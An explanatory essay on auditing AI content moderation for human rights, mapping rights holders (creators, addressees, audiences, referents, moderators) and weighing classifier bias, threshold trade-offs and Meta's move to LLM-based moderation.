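# Whose rights are at risk: identifying rights holders and conflicts between their rights when auditing AI systems

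## What rights holders, duty bearers and human rights audits are

A human rights audit of an AI system is a study of how the system affects people's rights. The auditor works out whom the system affects, which of their rights it could make harder to enjoy, and what happens to other people when the company acts to protect those rights. Auditors can examine any AI system, from a chatbot to a facial recognition tool. Social networks make good test cases because they use software to decide whose posts stay up and who sees them, and the people affected by those decisions often want opposite things. The vocabulary of these audits comes from philosophy and international law, and most of it predates AI.

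### Claims and duties

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished several meanings of "a right", and the one that matters most for an audit is the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty to that person to do it. An employee has a claim to wages because the employer has a duty to the employee to pay them, so an employer who withholds pay wrongs the employee in particular. Some claims put a duty on everyone else, such as a child's claim not to be abused.

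Hohfeld distinguished claims from privileges. A person has a privilege to do something when they have no duty not to do it. If a user has only a privilege to post a joke, she does no wrong by posting it, but nobody wrongs her by deleting it either. If she also has a claim against interference, whoever deletes the joke must be able to justify that to her. People arguing about free speech on social networks easily shift from one to the other.

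Claims also differ in what they require. Negative rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, require others to refrain from doing something, while positive rights, such as the right to medical care, require someone to provide something. The distinction isn't sharp, because a state has to pay for a legal system to enforce the right against assault, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Similarly, freedom from discrimination is a negative right, but a company can hardly honour it without paying people to test its software for bias.

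Human rights are the claims that every person has from birth, whatever their nationality, religion or status. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Henry Shue's idea that such a right justifies a demand that society guarantee people's actual enjoyment of some good against the standard threats to it.

Suppose a woman, angry about a parking dispute, posts her neighbour's name and home address on a social network, and strangers begin to threaten him. The neighbour is a rights holder because his privacy and safety are at risk. The woman is one too, because deleting her post would restrict her right to free expression. The state is a duty bearer because it must protect the man. So is the company that runs the network, and so is the woman, because individuals also have a duty not to violate other people's rights. An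 advertiser whose banner ran beside the post is only a stakeholder, because it has an interest in the outcome but none of its human rights are at risk.

One person can fall into two of these categories, as the woman does. The company is both a duty bearer and a stakeholder. Prabhakaran and colleagues leave platform owners off their list of rights holders in content moderation for the same reason that the advertiser is excluded. Usage varies, and *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), a guide from BSR, which carries out such assessments for technology companies, uses "affected stakeholders" as another name for rights holders. "Rights holder" is the safer term, because a process that counts everyone with an interest as a stakeholder can end up giving the advertiser and the threatened man equal representation.

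### The Declaration and the Covenant

Lists of human rights usually start from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Its 30 articles cover life, liberty and privacy, as well as working conditions, cultural life and a share in the benefits of science. The drafting committee had members from China, Chile, the Soviet Union, Lebanon and India as well as from the Western powers. According to the United Nations' *The International Bill of Human Rights* (1978), the Declaration was a first step towards a bill of rights with legal as well as moral force, which became a reality in 1976 when two treaties based on the Declaration took effect. One of the treaties deals with economic, social and cultural rights.

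The other, the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), or ICCPR, matters most for disputes about online speech. Its duties fall on states. Under Article 2, each state that joins must respect the rights in the treaty, ensure them for everyone within its territory and jurisdiction, and make sure that anyone whose rights are violated has an effective remedy. A social network cannot join the treaty and so cannot break it, but the treaty affects it indirectly through the duties of states. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), an interpretation by the expert body that oversees the ICCPR, requires states to protect people against private acts that would impair their freedom of opinion and expression, so far as those rights can apply between private parties.

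A few of the rights in the ICCPR are absolute, which means that no one may restrict them for any reason. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Absolute rights*, a guidance sheet for the public sector, lists five:

- freedom from torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment
- freedom from slavery and servitude
- freedom from imprisonment for inability to fulfil a contract
- freedom from retrospective criminal laws
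- recognition as a person before the law

The sheet does not list freedom to hold an opinion, but the UN Human Rights Committee allows no exceptions to or restrictions on this freedom, so it belongs in the same class.

Most other rights are qualified, and a state may restrict them under set conditions. Article 19 of the ICCPR gives absolute protection to holding an opinion (paragraph 1) but lets states restrict the expression of one (paragraphs 2 and 3), for instance to protect the rights or reputations of others, if the restriction passes a three-part legal test. The rights that a state may not suspend in a national emergency, listed in Article 4, are a separate category that people sometimes confuse with absolute rights. The list includes Article 18, on religion, even though states may limit how people practise a religion where public safety requires it.

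This difference determines which rights an auditor can weigh against each other. The woman's freedom to post and her neighbour's privacy are both qualified rights, so a company can look for a compromise between them. Freedom from torture is absolute, so if a system helped a police force torture detainees, no benefit to anyone else could justify it.

### What the UN expects of companies

The people who drafted the international human rights instruments had governments in mind, not companies, as Betsy Popken of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out at a symposium recorded in the National Academies' *How to Conduct a Human Rights Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The UN addressed this difficulty with a standard for business. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor and the UN's special representative on the subject, developed it over several years,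 and the Human Rights Council endorsed it in June 2011.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) rest on three pillars. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims need access to a remedy. Respecting human rights means that a company avoids infringing them, finds and addresses harm it is involved in, and provides a remedy, or cooperates in one, where it has caused or contributed to that harm. This responsibility applies to companies of every size and covers every internationally recognised human right. A company cannot offset a failure to respect rights by doing good elsewhere.

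How much a company should do depends on its part in the harm. A network whose own software wrongly deletes a post has caused the harm, and it should stop and put things right. A network that contributes to someone else's wrongdoing should end its contribution and use whatever influence it has over the wrongdoer to reduce any remaining harm. A company connected to the harm only through a business relationship should still use its influence, but it need not supply the remedy itself. The man whose address went online might well disagree with the company about which of these describes his case. The network's part was small if it only hosted the post, but the argument that it contributed is much stronger if its software pushed the post to thousands of strangers.

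The Guiding Principles are not a treaty and create no new obligations in international law. Their wording reflects this by giving states a "duty" and companies a "responsibility". The Principles carry no penalty, though a company that ignores them may face bad publicity and may also break some national law. Legislators have made parts of the approach binding. BSR points to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the platforms it covers to assess the risks their services pose to fundamental rights, and to a provision of the EU's AI Act for rights impact assessments by certain organisations that use high-risk AI.

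Calling a company a duty bearer is therefore partly a moral claim. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish human rights as moral claims from human rights as a body of law, and a user can have a moral claim on a network long before a court will hear it.

### Due diligence, impact assessment and technical audit

Human rights due diligence covers a company's conduct over time. Under the Guiding Principles, the company assesses its actual and potential effects on people's rights, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action worked, and reports on these steps externally. The process has no end date because a product's risks change with its users and with the politics of the places where they live.

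A human rights impact assessment covers the first of those steps, usually for one product, market or decision, before or after release. Assessors go through the full list of internationally recognised rights and consider how the product could affect each. They interview the product team, outside experts and, where they can, the people affected, and then rank the harms by severity and likelihood. BSR did this in 2019 for a Google Cloud tool that recognised celebrities in images and video. Lindsey Andersen of BSR told the symposium that the assessment had found risks to privacy, to free expression (a government could use the tool to censor content) and to the physical safety of celebrities, because someone might use the tool to threaten them. According to the National Academies, Google restricted the tool to professionally filmed media, let celebrities opt out and began to screen customers.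 A test of accuracy would have missed all of these risks, because even a tool that never misidentified anyone could be used in these ways, for example by a stalker.

In a technical audit, auditors examine the software. They typically choose one issue, define a measure for it and run the statistics, as Twitter did with its image-cropping algorithm. This produces numbers, which an impact assessment often cannot supply. But the auditors must first decide what to measure, and one way to do that is to work from a list of rights.

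People in the field often use "audit" and "assessment" interchangeably. BSR would reserve "audit" for a check against a clearly defined standard and call anything more open-ended an assessment. By that definition, most human rights audits are assessments, because nobody has set, for example, how many wrongful deletions are compatible with freedom of expression. The Digital Services Act separates the two by requiring platforms to assess their risks and auditors to then examine those assessments.

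### How moderation and recommendation work

When someone posts, a moderation model estimates how likely the post is to break a rule, or how toxic it is, usually as a number between 0 and 1. The company sets thresholds and attaches an action to each. For example, the software might delete posts that score above 0.95, and show those between 0.7 and 0.95 to fewer people or send them to a human moderator. Prabhakaran and colleagues report that Perspective API, a common scoring tool, gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a toxicity score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69, so a network that deleted everything above 0.8 would have removed only the first. Any threshold leaves some errors, and lowering it to miss fewer harmful posts (false negatives) means wrongly flagging more harmless ones (false positives). Human reviewers catch some of these errors, though they have biases of their own and may defer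 to the model's score, and the order in which they review posts determines whose posts wait. Many networks let users appeal a removal. A second reviewer, or sometimes other software, then checks the post, and the network restores it if the appeal succeeds.

A recommender system chooses what each user sees and in what order. It first narrows a pool of perhaps millions of posts to some hundreds or thousands of candidates, drawn from accounts the user follows and from material that similar users liked. Models then predict how likely the user is to click, like, comment on, share or keep watching each candidate. The system multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by the total. If a comment counts ten times as much as a like, a post with a 2 per cent chance of a comment (10 × 0.02 = 0.20) will outrank a post with a 15 per cent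 chance of a like (1 × 0.15 = 0.15), even if the comments are mostly angry. Further rules may then remove duplicates or push down borderline material. The user's response becomes data for later predictions. People are not told how their posts rank in other users' feeds, so they seldom have a decision to appeal against.

### The three questions

Prabhakaran and colleagues reduce the auditor's task to three questions: who the rights holders are, which of their rights are at risk, and how those risks interact with the claims of other rights holders. In the parking dispute, the first two are fairly easy. The third gets harder once the company moves from one post to a policy. Deleting the neighbour's address does the woman little harm. But if the network deletes every post that contains a street address, it will also take down a food bank's notice of where to collect parcels and a tenants' group's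 complaint about a building with no heating. An auditor who stopped after the second question would miss the people harmed by this policy, who had no part in the dispute.

There are several views on how to identify whose rights are at risk and handle conflicts between them. One is to map people by role, with separate entries for the writer of a post, its target and the moderator who reviews it. The Guiding Principles say that a company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe. Human rights lawyers ask whether each restriction is proportionate, meaning that it limits a right no more than its aim justifies. Advocates of participation want the affected people themselves to name the risks, because an auditor working from a desk can overlook whole groups. Some critics doubt that individual rights are the right unit of analysis, since a system can damage a society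 without giving any one member much to complain of.

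## Mapping people by their role in moderated content

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that an auditor start with a piece of content and identify how each person is related to it. They were responding to a gap in research on biased software, and cite a survey of 146 papers on bias in language-processing models that found only limited engagement with why the bias was harmful, in what ways, or to whom. Showing that a classifier scores one group's posts as more toxic doesn't establish who loses a post because of it, who is spared an insult, or which of their rights are involved.

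### The five roles

Prabhakaran and colleagues imagine a platform where people write and read one another's text, and identify five kinds of rights holder. The table lists each role with the UDHR articles that come up in their discussion.

| Role | Relation to the post | Rights at stake, with UDHR articles |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | Writes it | Freedom from discrimination (2), freedom of thought (18), opinion and expression (19), assembly and association (20), participation in cultural life (27) |
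| Addressee | Is the person it is directed at | Security (3), freedom from degrading treatment (5), privacy and reputation (12), assembly and association (20), an adequate standard of living (25) |
| Audience | Sees it on the platform | Receiving information and ideas (19), assembly and association (20) |
| Referent | Is the person it names or implies | Freedom from discrimination (2 and 7), security (3), privacy and reputation (12), assembly and association (20) |
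| Moderator | May have to review it | Just and favourable conditions of work (23) |

In the parking dispute, the woman is the creator and her neighbour is the referent. If she tags him in the post, he is also an addressee. The strangers who read the post are the audience until they send him threats, which makes them creators of new posts addressed to him. A whole community can also have a role. If a post spreads a dangerous lie about an ethnic minority, every member is a referent, including people who have never used the platform and have no account to complain from.

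Freedom from degrading treatment (Article 5) is an absolute right, so an auditor who filed every humiliating insult under it would have to call for removing them all, however much that restricted speech. Prabhakaran and colleagues mention the article when they explain how to recognise harmful content, but they do not discuss this consequence. It seems safer to file ordinary abuse under security or reputation, which a platform can weigh against expression, and to keep Article 5 for the worst cases.

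Referents do not always want a post taken down. Someone injured in an air strike may need the footage as evidence. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a review of automated removal for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, includes documentation of human rights abuses among the material lost. It quotes a 2020 warning from Human Rights Watch that nobody can know how much potential evidence of serious crimes is disappearing. In those cases, the creator and the referent both want the post to stay up, and the platform's rule against violent content works against both of them.

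### Harmful posts and automatic removal

The first of the four scenarios in Prabhakaran and colleagues has no moderation. Creators exercise their freedom of opinion and expression, and some of what they write is harmful. Whether a post counts as harmful can depend on whether it conflicts with other people's rights, a narrower test than whether it offends them. An obscene rant about the weather, for example, may offend many readers without threatening anyone's rights.

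The harm to an addressee often comes from the audience. Article 3 covers the addressee's security against anyone the post incites, so the auditor has to consider who reads the post as well as what it says. An accusation against a shopkeeper might be harmless among forty friends but dangerous if forty thousand angry strangers read it. Abuse can also drive people out of a conversation. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that if people can be said to "assemble" online, harmful content affects freedom of assembly for everyone who takes part.

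In the second scenario, the platform installs software that removes posts it scores as toxic. This protects addressees and referents but creates new risks for creators, who may lose a post and with it some of their freedom to take part in their community's culture. Article 19 covers receiving information as well as imparting it, so a wrongful removal also harms the audience, while a missed threat exposes them to the same harms as in the first scenario.

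However, Prabhakaran and colleagues note that correct removals count in the software's favour. An auditor should therefore compare the software with what the platform would be like without it, or with people doing the same job, rather than with a standard of perfection that no system meets.

Companies' statistics have often covered only one or two of the roles. EFF recalls that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 per cent before any human saw it. That figure reflects how quickly Facebook detected the content it removed. It doesn't show how much extremist content Facebook missed, which an addressee would want to know, or how much reporting it took down by mistake, which would concern a journalist in Syria.

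### Names, identity terms and dialects

The third scenario adds bias. Prabhakaran and colleagues reported in 2022 that Perspective API gave the sentence "I am a deaf person" a toxicity score of 0.44, against 0.08 for "I am a person". Neither sentence would have crossed a threshold of 0.8, but if a platform showed posts scoring above 0.4 to fewer people, fewer would have seen a deaf user's introduction, and the user would probably never have found out.

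According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the Google unit will shut down its Perspective API after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and fewer customers want a standalone tool. Researchers had used the API as a measuring instrument, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from its closure for research on language and the evaluation of AI models. Once it closes, nobody will be able to run the two sentences through it again. The example still illustrates how identity terms can raise a score, but it isn't evidence about platforms that use a different tool.

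Prabhakaran and colleagues use such examples to show that biases which look alike in the statistics hurt different people.

The tool gives a higher score to hating Justin Timberlake than to hating Rihanna, so people who write about Timberlake lose some freedom of expression. Rihanna also has a grievance, because more abuse of her would get through. The people who write about Timberlake are unlikely to belong to any protected group, so there may be no discrimination. If the higher-scoring name belongs to a religious leader, though, the people who write about him will mostly be his followers, and the platform will remove a disproportionate share of one religion's posts.

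A bias against an identity term such as "deaf" harms referents, because fewer posts about deaf people survive moderation and the public hears less about them. Prabhakaran and colleagues worry that a group the public seldom hears about may find it harder to exercise other rights, such as access to justice. The bias also harms creators, including many deaf people, who are more likely than others to write about deafness, and hearing people such as a parent asking for advice about a deaf child.

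A classifier that classifies African American English as toxic will flag posts written in the dialect on any topic, even an everyday one like breakfast. This harms creators from one community and the readers they write for. It affects both their freedom of expression and their right to non-discrimination, because they have less freedom of expression than others for a discriminatory reason.

The auditor also needs a different test for each bias. Swapping one name or identity term for another in the same sentence will expose the first two. To test for dialect bias, the auditor needs matched texts from people who speak the dialect, because changing a single word won't reveal it.

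More recent tests have found the same biases in other tools. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran text in African American English and Standard American English through toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model. On average, the model scored the African American English as 1.8 times more toxic and gave it scores 8.8 times higher for "identity hate". A ratio of averages does not show how many posts a platform would remove. If the typical scores were 0.09 and 0.05, say, a platform that deleted only posts above a threshold of 0.8 might treat the two groups much alike. Ghimire's paper includes an interactive tool that lets users set the threshold, and it argues that the more worrying harm comes from this threshold, which seems neutral but was chosen by a person.

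*Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The services frequently relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. All five also missed too much coded hate that contained no identity term, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. Together these failures are worse than either alone, because they can harm the same person both as a speaker and as a target. A gay man may have a harmless post removed because it contains the word "gay", then receive abuse that the same software lets through because it contains no identity term.

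### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose people write 1,000,000 posts a day on a platform, of which 10,000 are harmful. Of the 990,000 harmless posts, 50,000 are in a minority dialect. At a lenient threshold, the software catches 80 per cent of the harmful posts and wrongly removes 2 per cent of the harmless dialect posts and 1 per cent of the other harmless posts. At a strict threshold, it catches 90 per cent of the harmful posts and wrongly removes 6 per cent of the harmless dialect posts and 3 per cent of the other harmless posts.

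| Posts per day (invented figures) | Lenient | Strict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts removed, of 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 | +1,000 |
| Harmless dialect posts removed, of 50,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 | +2,000 |
| Other harmless posts removed, of 940,000 | 9,400 | 28,200 | +18,800 |
| All wrong removals | 10,400 | 31,200 | +20,800 |

Addressees and referents gain from the strict threshold because it removes another 1,000 harmful posts, which halves the number left up. Creators lose 20,800 more harmless posts, about 21 for each extra harmful post removed, and their readers lose access to them. This is because harmless posts outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so a small rise in the error rate among them produces many errors.

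Dialect speakers write about 5 per cent of the harmless posts, but their posts make up nearly 10 per cent of the wrong removals. That share is the same at both thresholds, as is the two-to-one ratio between the error rates for dialect speakers and other users. An auditor who tracked only the ratio would miss that dialect speakers wrongly lose three times as many posts at the strict threshold.

The platform could use a more forgiving threshold for posts in the dialect, so that fewer of their creators would lose posts. But more harmful posts in the dialect would also stay up, and many of the people who received them would presumably be dialect speakers themselves. Prabhakaran and colleagues warn more generally that measures reducing the risk to creators may increase the risk to the audience.

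### Human reviewers

The platform might also ask people to review the doubtful cases, which is the fourth scenario in Prabhakaran and colleagues. In the invented example, 21,800 posts a day fall between the two thresholds, and 1,000 of them are harmful. If reviewers judged them all correctly, the platform would catch as many harmful posts as at the strict threshold, while wrongly removing only as many posts as at the lenient one. At a minute per post, this would take about 363 hours a day, or 45 people reading for eight hours each without a break. The auditor would need to weigh the benefit of this review against the concern in the fifth row of the first table.

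Human review also changes the effect of a bias. Suppose the software gives high scores to posts that mention deaf people. If the platform deletes those posts automatically, the bias harms deaf people. If it sends them to reviewers, highest scores first, reviewers see abuse of deaf people sooner than abuse of others. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that a bias towards false positives could improve a group's safety in this way. The benefit shrinks if reviewers defer to the score, and threats to other people may wait longer for review.

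Moderators have their own rights under Article 23, which covers conditions of work. Prabhakaran and colleagues are concerned about two of them: fair pay, and safety, because moderators continually see distressing material. In the best-known complaints, former outsourced moderators in Kenya took legal action against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They described severe mental health problems after reviewing graphic content for as little as $1.50 an hour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026), a summary of reporting by the *Guardian*. EFF likewise describes the mental health consequences of the work as devastating and the pay as often low. These accounts establish that the harm is real and serious, but not what share of moderators fall ill or how much exposure is too much. An auditor would need both to set a limit on daily exposure.

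A platform can reduce wrongful removals by hiring more human reviewers, but this exposes more people to disturbing content. That exposure is easy to overlook because most accounts of moderation describe human review as a safeguard without mentioning the reviewers. One of the main strengths of mapping people by role is that it includes them.

### Moderation by large language models

Moderation software has changed since 2022. Older classifiers returned only a score, but a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take a post and the platform's written rule as input and give a reason for its decision. This changes the risks attached to people's roles but not the roles themselves.

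In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors and deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules, once they consistently outperformed its current methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the vendors that had supplied human moderators, and identifies the new tools as LLMs. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report, LLMs had replaced half of all requests for human review by June, and Meta aimed to have them handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year.

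The early results are good for people targeted by harmful content. The new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities, who are referents of the fake accounts, fell by more than 80 per cent. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) also credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 per cent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

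Bot Mutiny reports that, for moderation more generally, the systems in Meta's latest tests made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 per cent more violations. On these figures, both creators and addressees benefit. No change of threshold could achieve this in the invented example, but a better model can reduce both error rates at once. This is evidence against the criticism that automation is a straight exchange of free speech for efficiency.

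Even if mistakes fall on average, they can rise for some groups. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 50 of them on posts in a small language. An LLM that makes 13 per cent fewer would make 870. Mistakes in the small language could still double to 100 if mistakes everywhere else fell from 950 to 770. To rule this out, an auditor would need Meta's figures by language and by group.

The same goes for precision, the share of removals and other enforcement actions that were correct. By the end of June 2026 it averaged about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. This is much better than the invented example, where precision is 43 per cent at the lenient threshold and 22 per cent at the strict one, but the number of wrong removals could still be large. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*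 (2025) reports that hundreds of billions of pieces of content were produced on the two networks in three months, and that Meta removed less than 1 per cent of them. If it removed one in a thousand of 200 billion, that would be 200 million removals, and at 91 per cent precision 18 million of them would be wrong. Precision also does not measure how much abuse stays up, so an auditor needs the prevalence figures for that.

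Some of Meta's own employees are much less positive. Several told the *Guardian* anonymously in November 2026 that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They described "skeleton teams" of reviewers and said that users now found it harder to get a mistake corrected. Bot Mutiny adds that Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, documented 210 account takedowns on Meta's networks in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The group's count does not separate AI errors from human decisions, and Meta attributes most of the takedowns in Brazil to court orders or electoral rules. The employees' complaint about appeals is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what happens to a creator after an error, which an average error rate does not measure.

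### Errors by group and by language

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests LLMs as hate speech classifiers. The Chinese model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 per cent of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6 per cent of those about any other group. The gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points when the sentences compared were identical except for the identity named. Much of the original gap came from the test's contents, because 8 of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people involved slurs that members of the group had reclaimed, and the test had no equivalent sentences for most other groups.

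The paper treats this as a fact about benchmarks, which is fair as a description of how the model handles the word "Black". But the reclaimed slurs matter a great deal for a rights audit, because the people who use them are mostly members of the group, and they lose their posts whether the cause is the identity term or the slur. On the map, the problem has moved from referents to creators. The rate is also estimated from only thirteen errors, and the uncertainty range for the smaller gap runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points.

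For missed hate, by contrast, the differences between groups persisted even when the sentences were otherwise identical, so the models protected some groups less well than others against the same words. An audit that counted only wrongful removals would not have found these differences.

The model MiniMax also misclassified 27 of 173 counter-speech posts, which quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. Sometimes the model's explanation identified the hate speech as a quotation, but the model penalised the post anyway. The creators of these posts are often the addressees of the original abuse, and they lose their reply to it. An older classifier might have made the same mistake without giving any explanation, whereas the LLM's explanation at least gives users something to dispute.

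*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reports a related problem in emotion detection, which is a different task from moderation. The best-performing models wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in African American Vernacular English than in general American English, and GPT-4o-mini missed joy about four times as often. A moderation system that took tone into account could have the same problem. These are older models, and the paper also found that further training on a range of dialects made the results fairer without introducing major errors elsewhere.

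Language produces larger differences than any of these. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. This could be one of the greatest benefits of LLMs, since people whose language had no moderation were living in the first scenario. However, the systems may not be equally accurate in every language they cover. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research on AfriHate, a collection of hate speech data in fifteen African languages, which found that performance depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate paper also reports cases in the Global South where abuse went unmoderated and others where software censored harmless posts because of a keyword taken out of context. Datasets built around single languages poorly cover people who switch between languages in one sentence or write one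 language in the script of another.

Part of the explanation is who labelled the data. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found that labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contained inconsistencies and inaccuracies, partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke these languages.

When a model moderates video, errors can arise before it judges the content. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) describes a model for moderating video and live streams whose speech recognition had an error rate of 6.5 per cent in English and 45.5 per cent in Arabic. One of Google's Gemma models had an error rate of 22 per cent on the same Arabic test, so the difficulty of the language explains only part of the gap. Speech recognition errors do not necessarily lead to wrong removals, because the model also processes the images. But an error rate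 of nearly half is still a serious problem, and the paper calls for checking moderation performance separately in each language.

### What changes for moderators

Perhaps the strongest rights-based argument for automation is that it spares people from reviewing the worst material. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks better suited to AI. If software takes over most of that work, fewer people will spend their days watching beheadings and child abuse, which is a gain even if the software is no more accurate than the human reviewers were.

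The gain comes with losses that fall partly on the same people. Article 23 of the UDHR covers the right to work and protection against unemployment as well as decent conditions, so a moderator who loses a harmful job could invoke it both for and against the change. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian university, notes that many of those likely to lose their jobs had helped to train the AI, often at a personal cost. According to heise, Meta trained its LLMs partly on reviewers' earlier decisions in appeals. EFF adds that people hired to train moderation models face much the same conditions as moderators did. Some of the exposure has therefore moved to a different workforce. An auditor could easily miss these workers, because someone who labels training data for a contractor never reviews a live post. The auditor would have to broaden Prabhakaran and colleagues' definition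 of a moderator to include them.

The moderators who remain may see less graphic material overall, or they may receive only the cases that were too difficult for the software, with less routine work in between. It is unclear from the published plans which will happen. An auditor would want records of exposure per person before and after the change, along with sick leave and access to counselling, and should ask for the contractors' records too. A fall in the total number of graphic posts that humans review would not show that each moderator sees less, since it could come entirely from having fewer reviewers.

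### Who checks the new systems

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, welcomed the March plan with reservations. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw possible benefits for several of the roles, such as fewer wrongful removals and less exposure to harmful content for reviewers. They also worried that LLMs would decide what speech stays up without human rights necessarily being central to those decisions, and asked for regular audits based on actual performance.

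On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into the use of LLMs in content moderation. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks the public how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, and how to test and audit the system. Unlike outside researchers, the Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system. It intends to produce guidance for the whole industry.

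Groups in this debate focus on people in different roles, and each may be right about the people it focuses on. CyberWell (2026), which monitors antisemitism online, is concerned with addressees and referents. It told the inquiry about inconsistent enforcement against accounts with a large reach that repeatedly spread hateful content. ECNL, a European group that defends civil society organisations, is more worried about creators. Its *Algorithmic gatekeepers* points out that the data used to train LLMs often contains too little protest and dissident speech, and that most platforms use ready-made models, so an error in one model can silence people on many platforms at once. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* focuses on people in the Global South, where online abuse has sometimes turned quickly into persecution offline and where cuts to safety staff could therefore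 be most dangerous.

EFF accepts that automation is here to stay. The second part of its analysis makes eight recommendations, among them that automated tools should help human moderators without replacing them, that companies should regularly audit for bias with particular attention to low-resource languages and conflict zones, and that human moderators should decide appeals promptly. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account. Users can still appeal against the removal of a single post, but Meta does not promise that a person will decide those appeals. For creators in the 8 or 9 per cent of cases that Meta gets wrong, who decides their appeal may matter more than another small improvement in accuracy.

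### Which claim should win

A completed map shows whom a policy affects and which of their rights are at risk, but the auditor still has to decide what the platform should do. Prabhakaran and colleagues offer no rule for this. They say that platforms must balance the rights at play, and they describe their example as a way to bring out competing considerations, not as a blueprint.

The difficulty is greatest when the competing claims come from people in similar positions. For example, a Black woman might post a screenshot of a racist message she received to expose its sender. She is the creator of the new post and the addressee of the old message, and she wants the screenshot to stay up. Another Black user sees it in his feed and is exposed to the slur. He is part of the audience and, since the slur is about people like him, also a referent. The auditor can correctly record both people's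 roles and rights, Article 19 for her and Article 7 for him, and still not know whose claim should prevail. A warning screen over the image might satisfy both, but if it doesn't, someone has to rank the claims on other grounds.

Counting the people affected does not settle the conflict either. In the invented example, the strict threshold removes 1,000 more harmful posts but also wrongly removes 20,800 more harmless ones. Many people would accept that trade-off if the 1,000 posts were credible death threats, especially if a quick appeal could restore the harmless posts, but hardly anyone would if the 1,000 were mild insults. The roles and the articles could be the same in both cases.

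## Ranking risks by how severe they are

Most practitioners in business and human rights prioritise harms by severity, so a death threat would rank above a mild insult. They consider every internationally recognised right to avoid missing anything, and then address the most severe harms first.

The long list matters because people tend to find the risks they already know about. According to BSR, assessors who rely on a ready-made catalogue of harms, or who start from nothing, are more exposed to the biases of their own profession and culture. An auditor who thinks of moderation as a free speech problem will probably also consider privacy and discrimination. But she might not think of the right to form a trade union unless it is on her list, so she might never check whether a spam filter that catches batches of identical posts also catches strike notices.

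### Scale, scope, remediability and likelihood

Under the commentary to Principle 14 of the UN Guiding Principles, the severity of a harm depends on three things:

- scale, which is how grave the harm is for the people it affects
- scope, which is how many people it affects
- remediability, which is how far a remedy could return those people to the position they were in before, or to an equivalent one

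Under Principle 24, a company first addresses the most severe harms and any that delay would make impossible to put right. It remains responsible for the less severe harms. The company judges severity by comparing the harms it has found with one another, so there is no fixed level below which a harm stops counting.

Assessors usually consider likelihood as well as severity, although the Guiding Principles do not treat it as part of severity. BSR calls the combination of severity and likelihood "salience" and rates each of the four criteria on a five-point scale. The table gives the bottom, middle and top of BSR's standard scales in shortened form.

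| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Indirect or minimal harm to well-being | Direct or serious harm | Irreversible harm |
| Scope | The smallest share of the relevant population | A majority of it | All of it, or a significant part |
| Remediability | A remedy would restore people's position | A remedy may help to | A remedy will not |
| Likelihood | 0–10 per cent | 40–70 per cent | 90–100 per cent |

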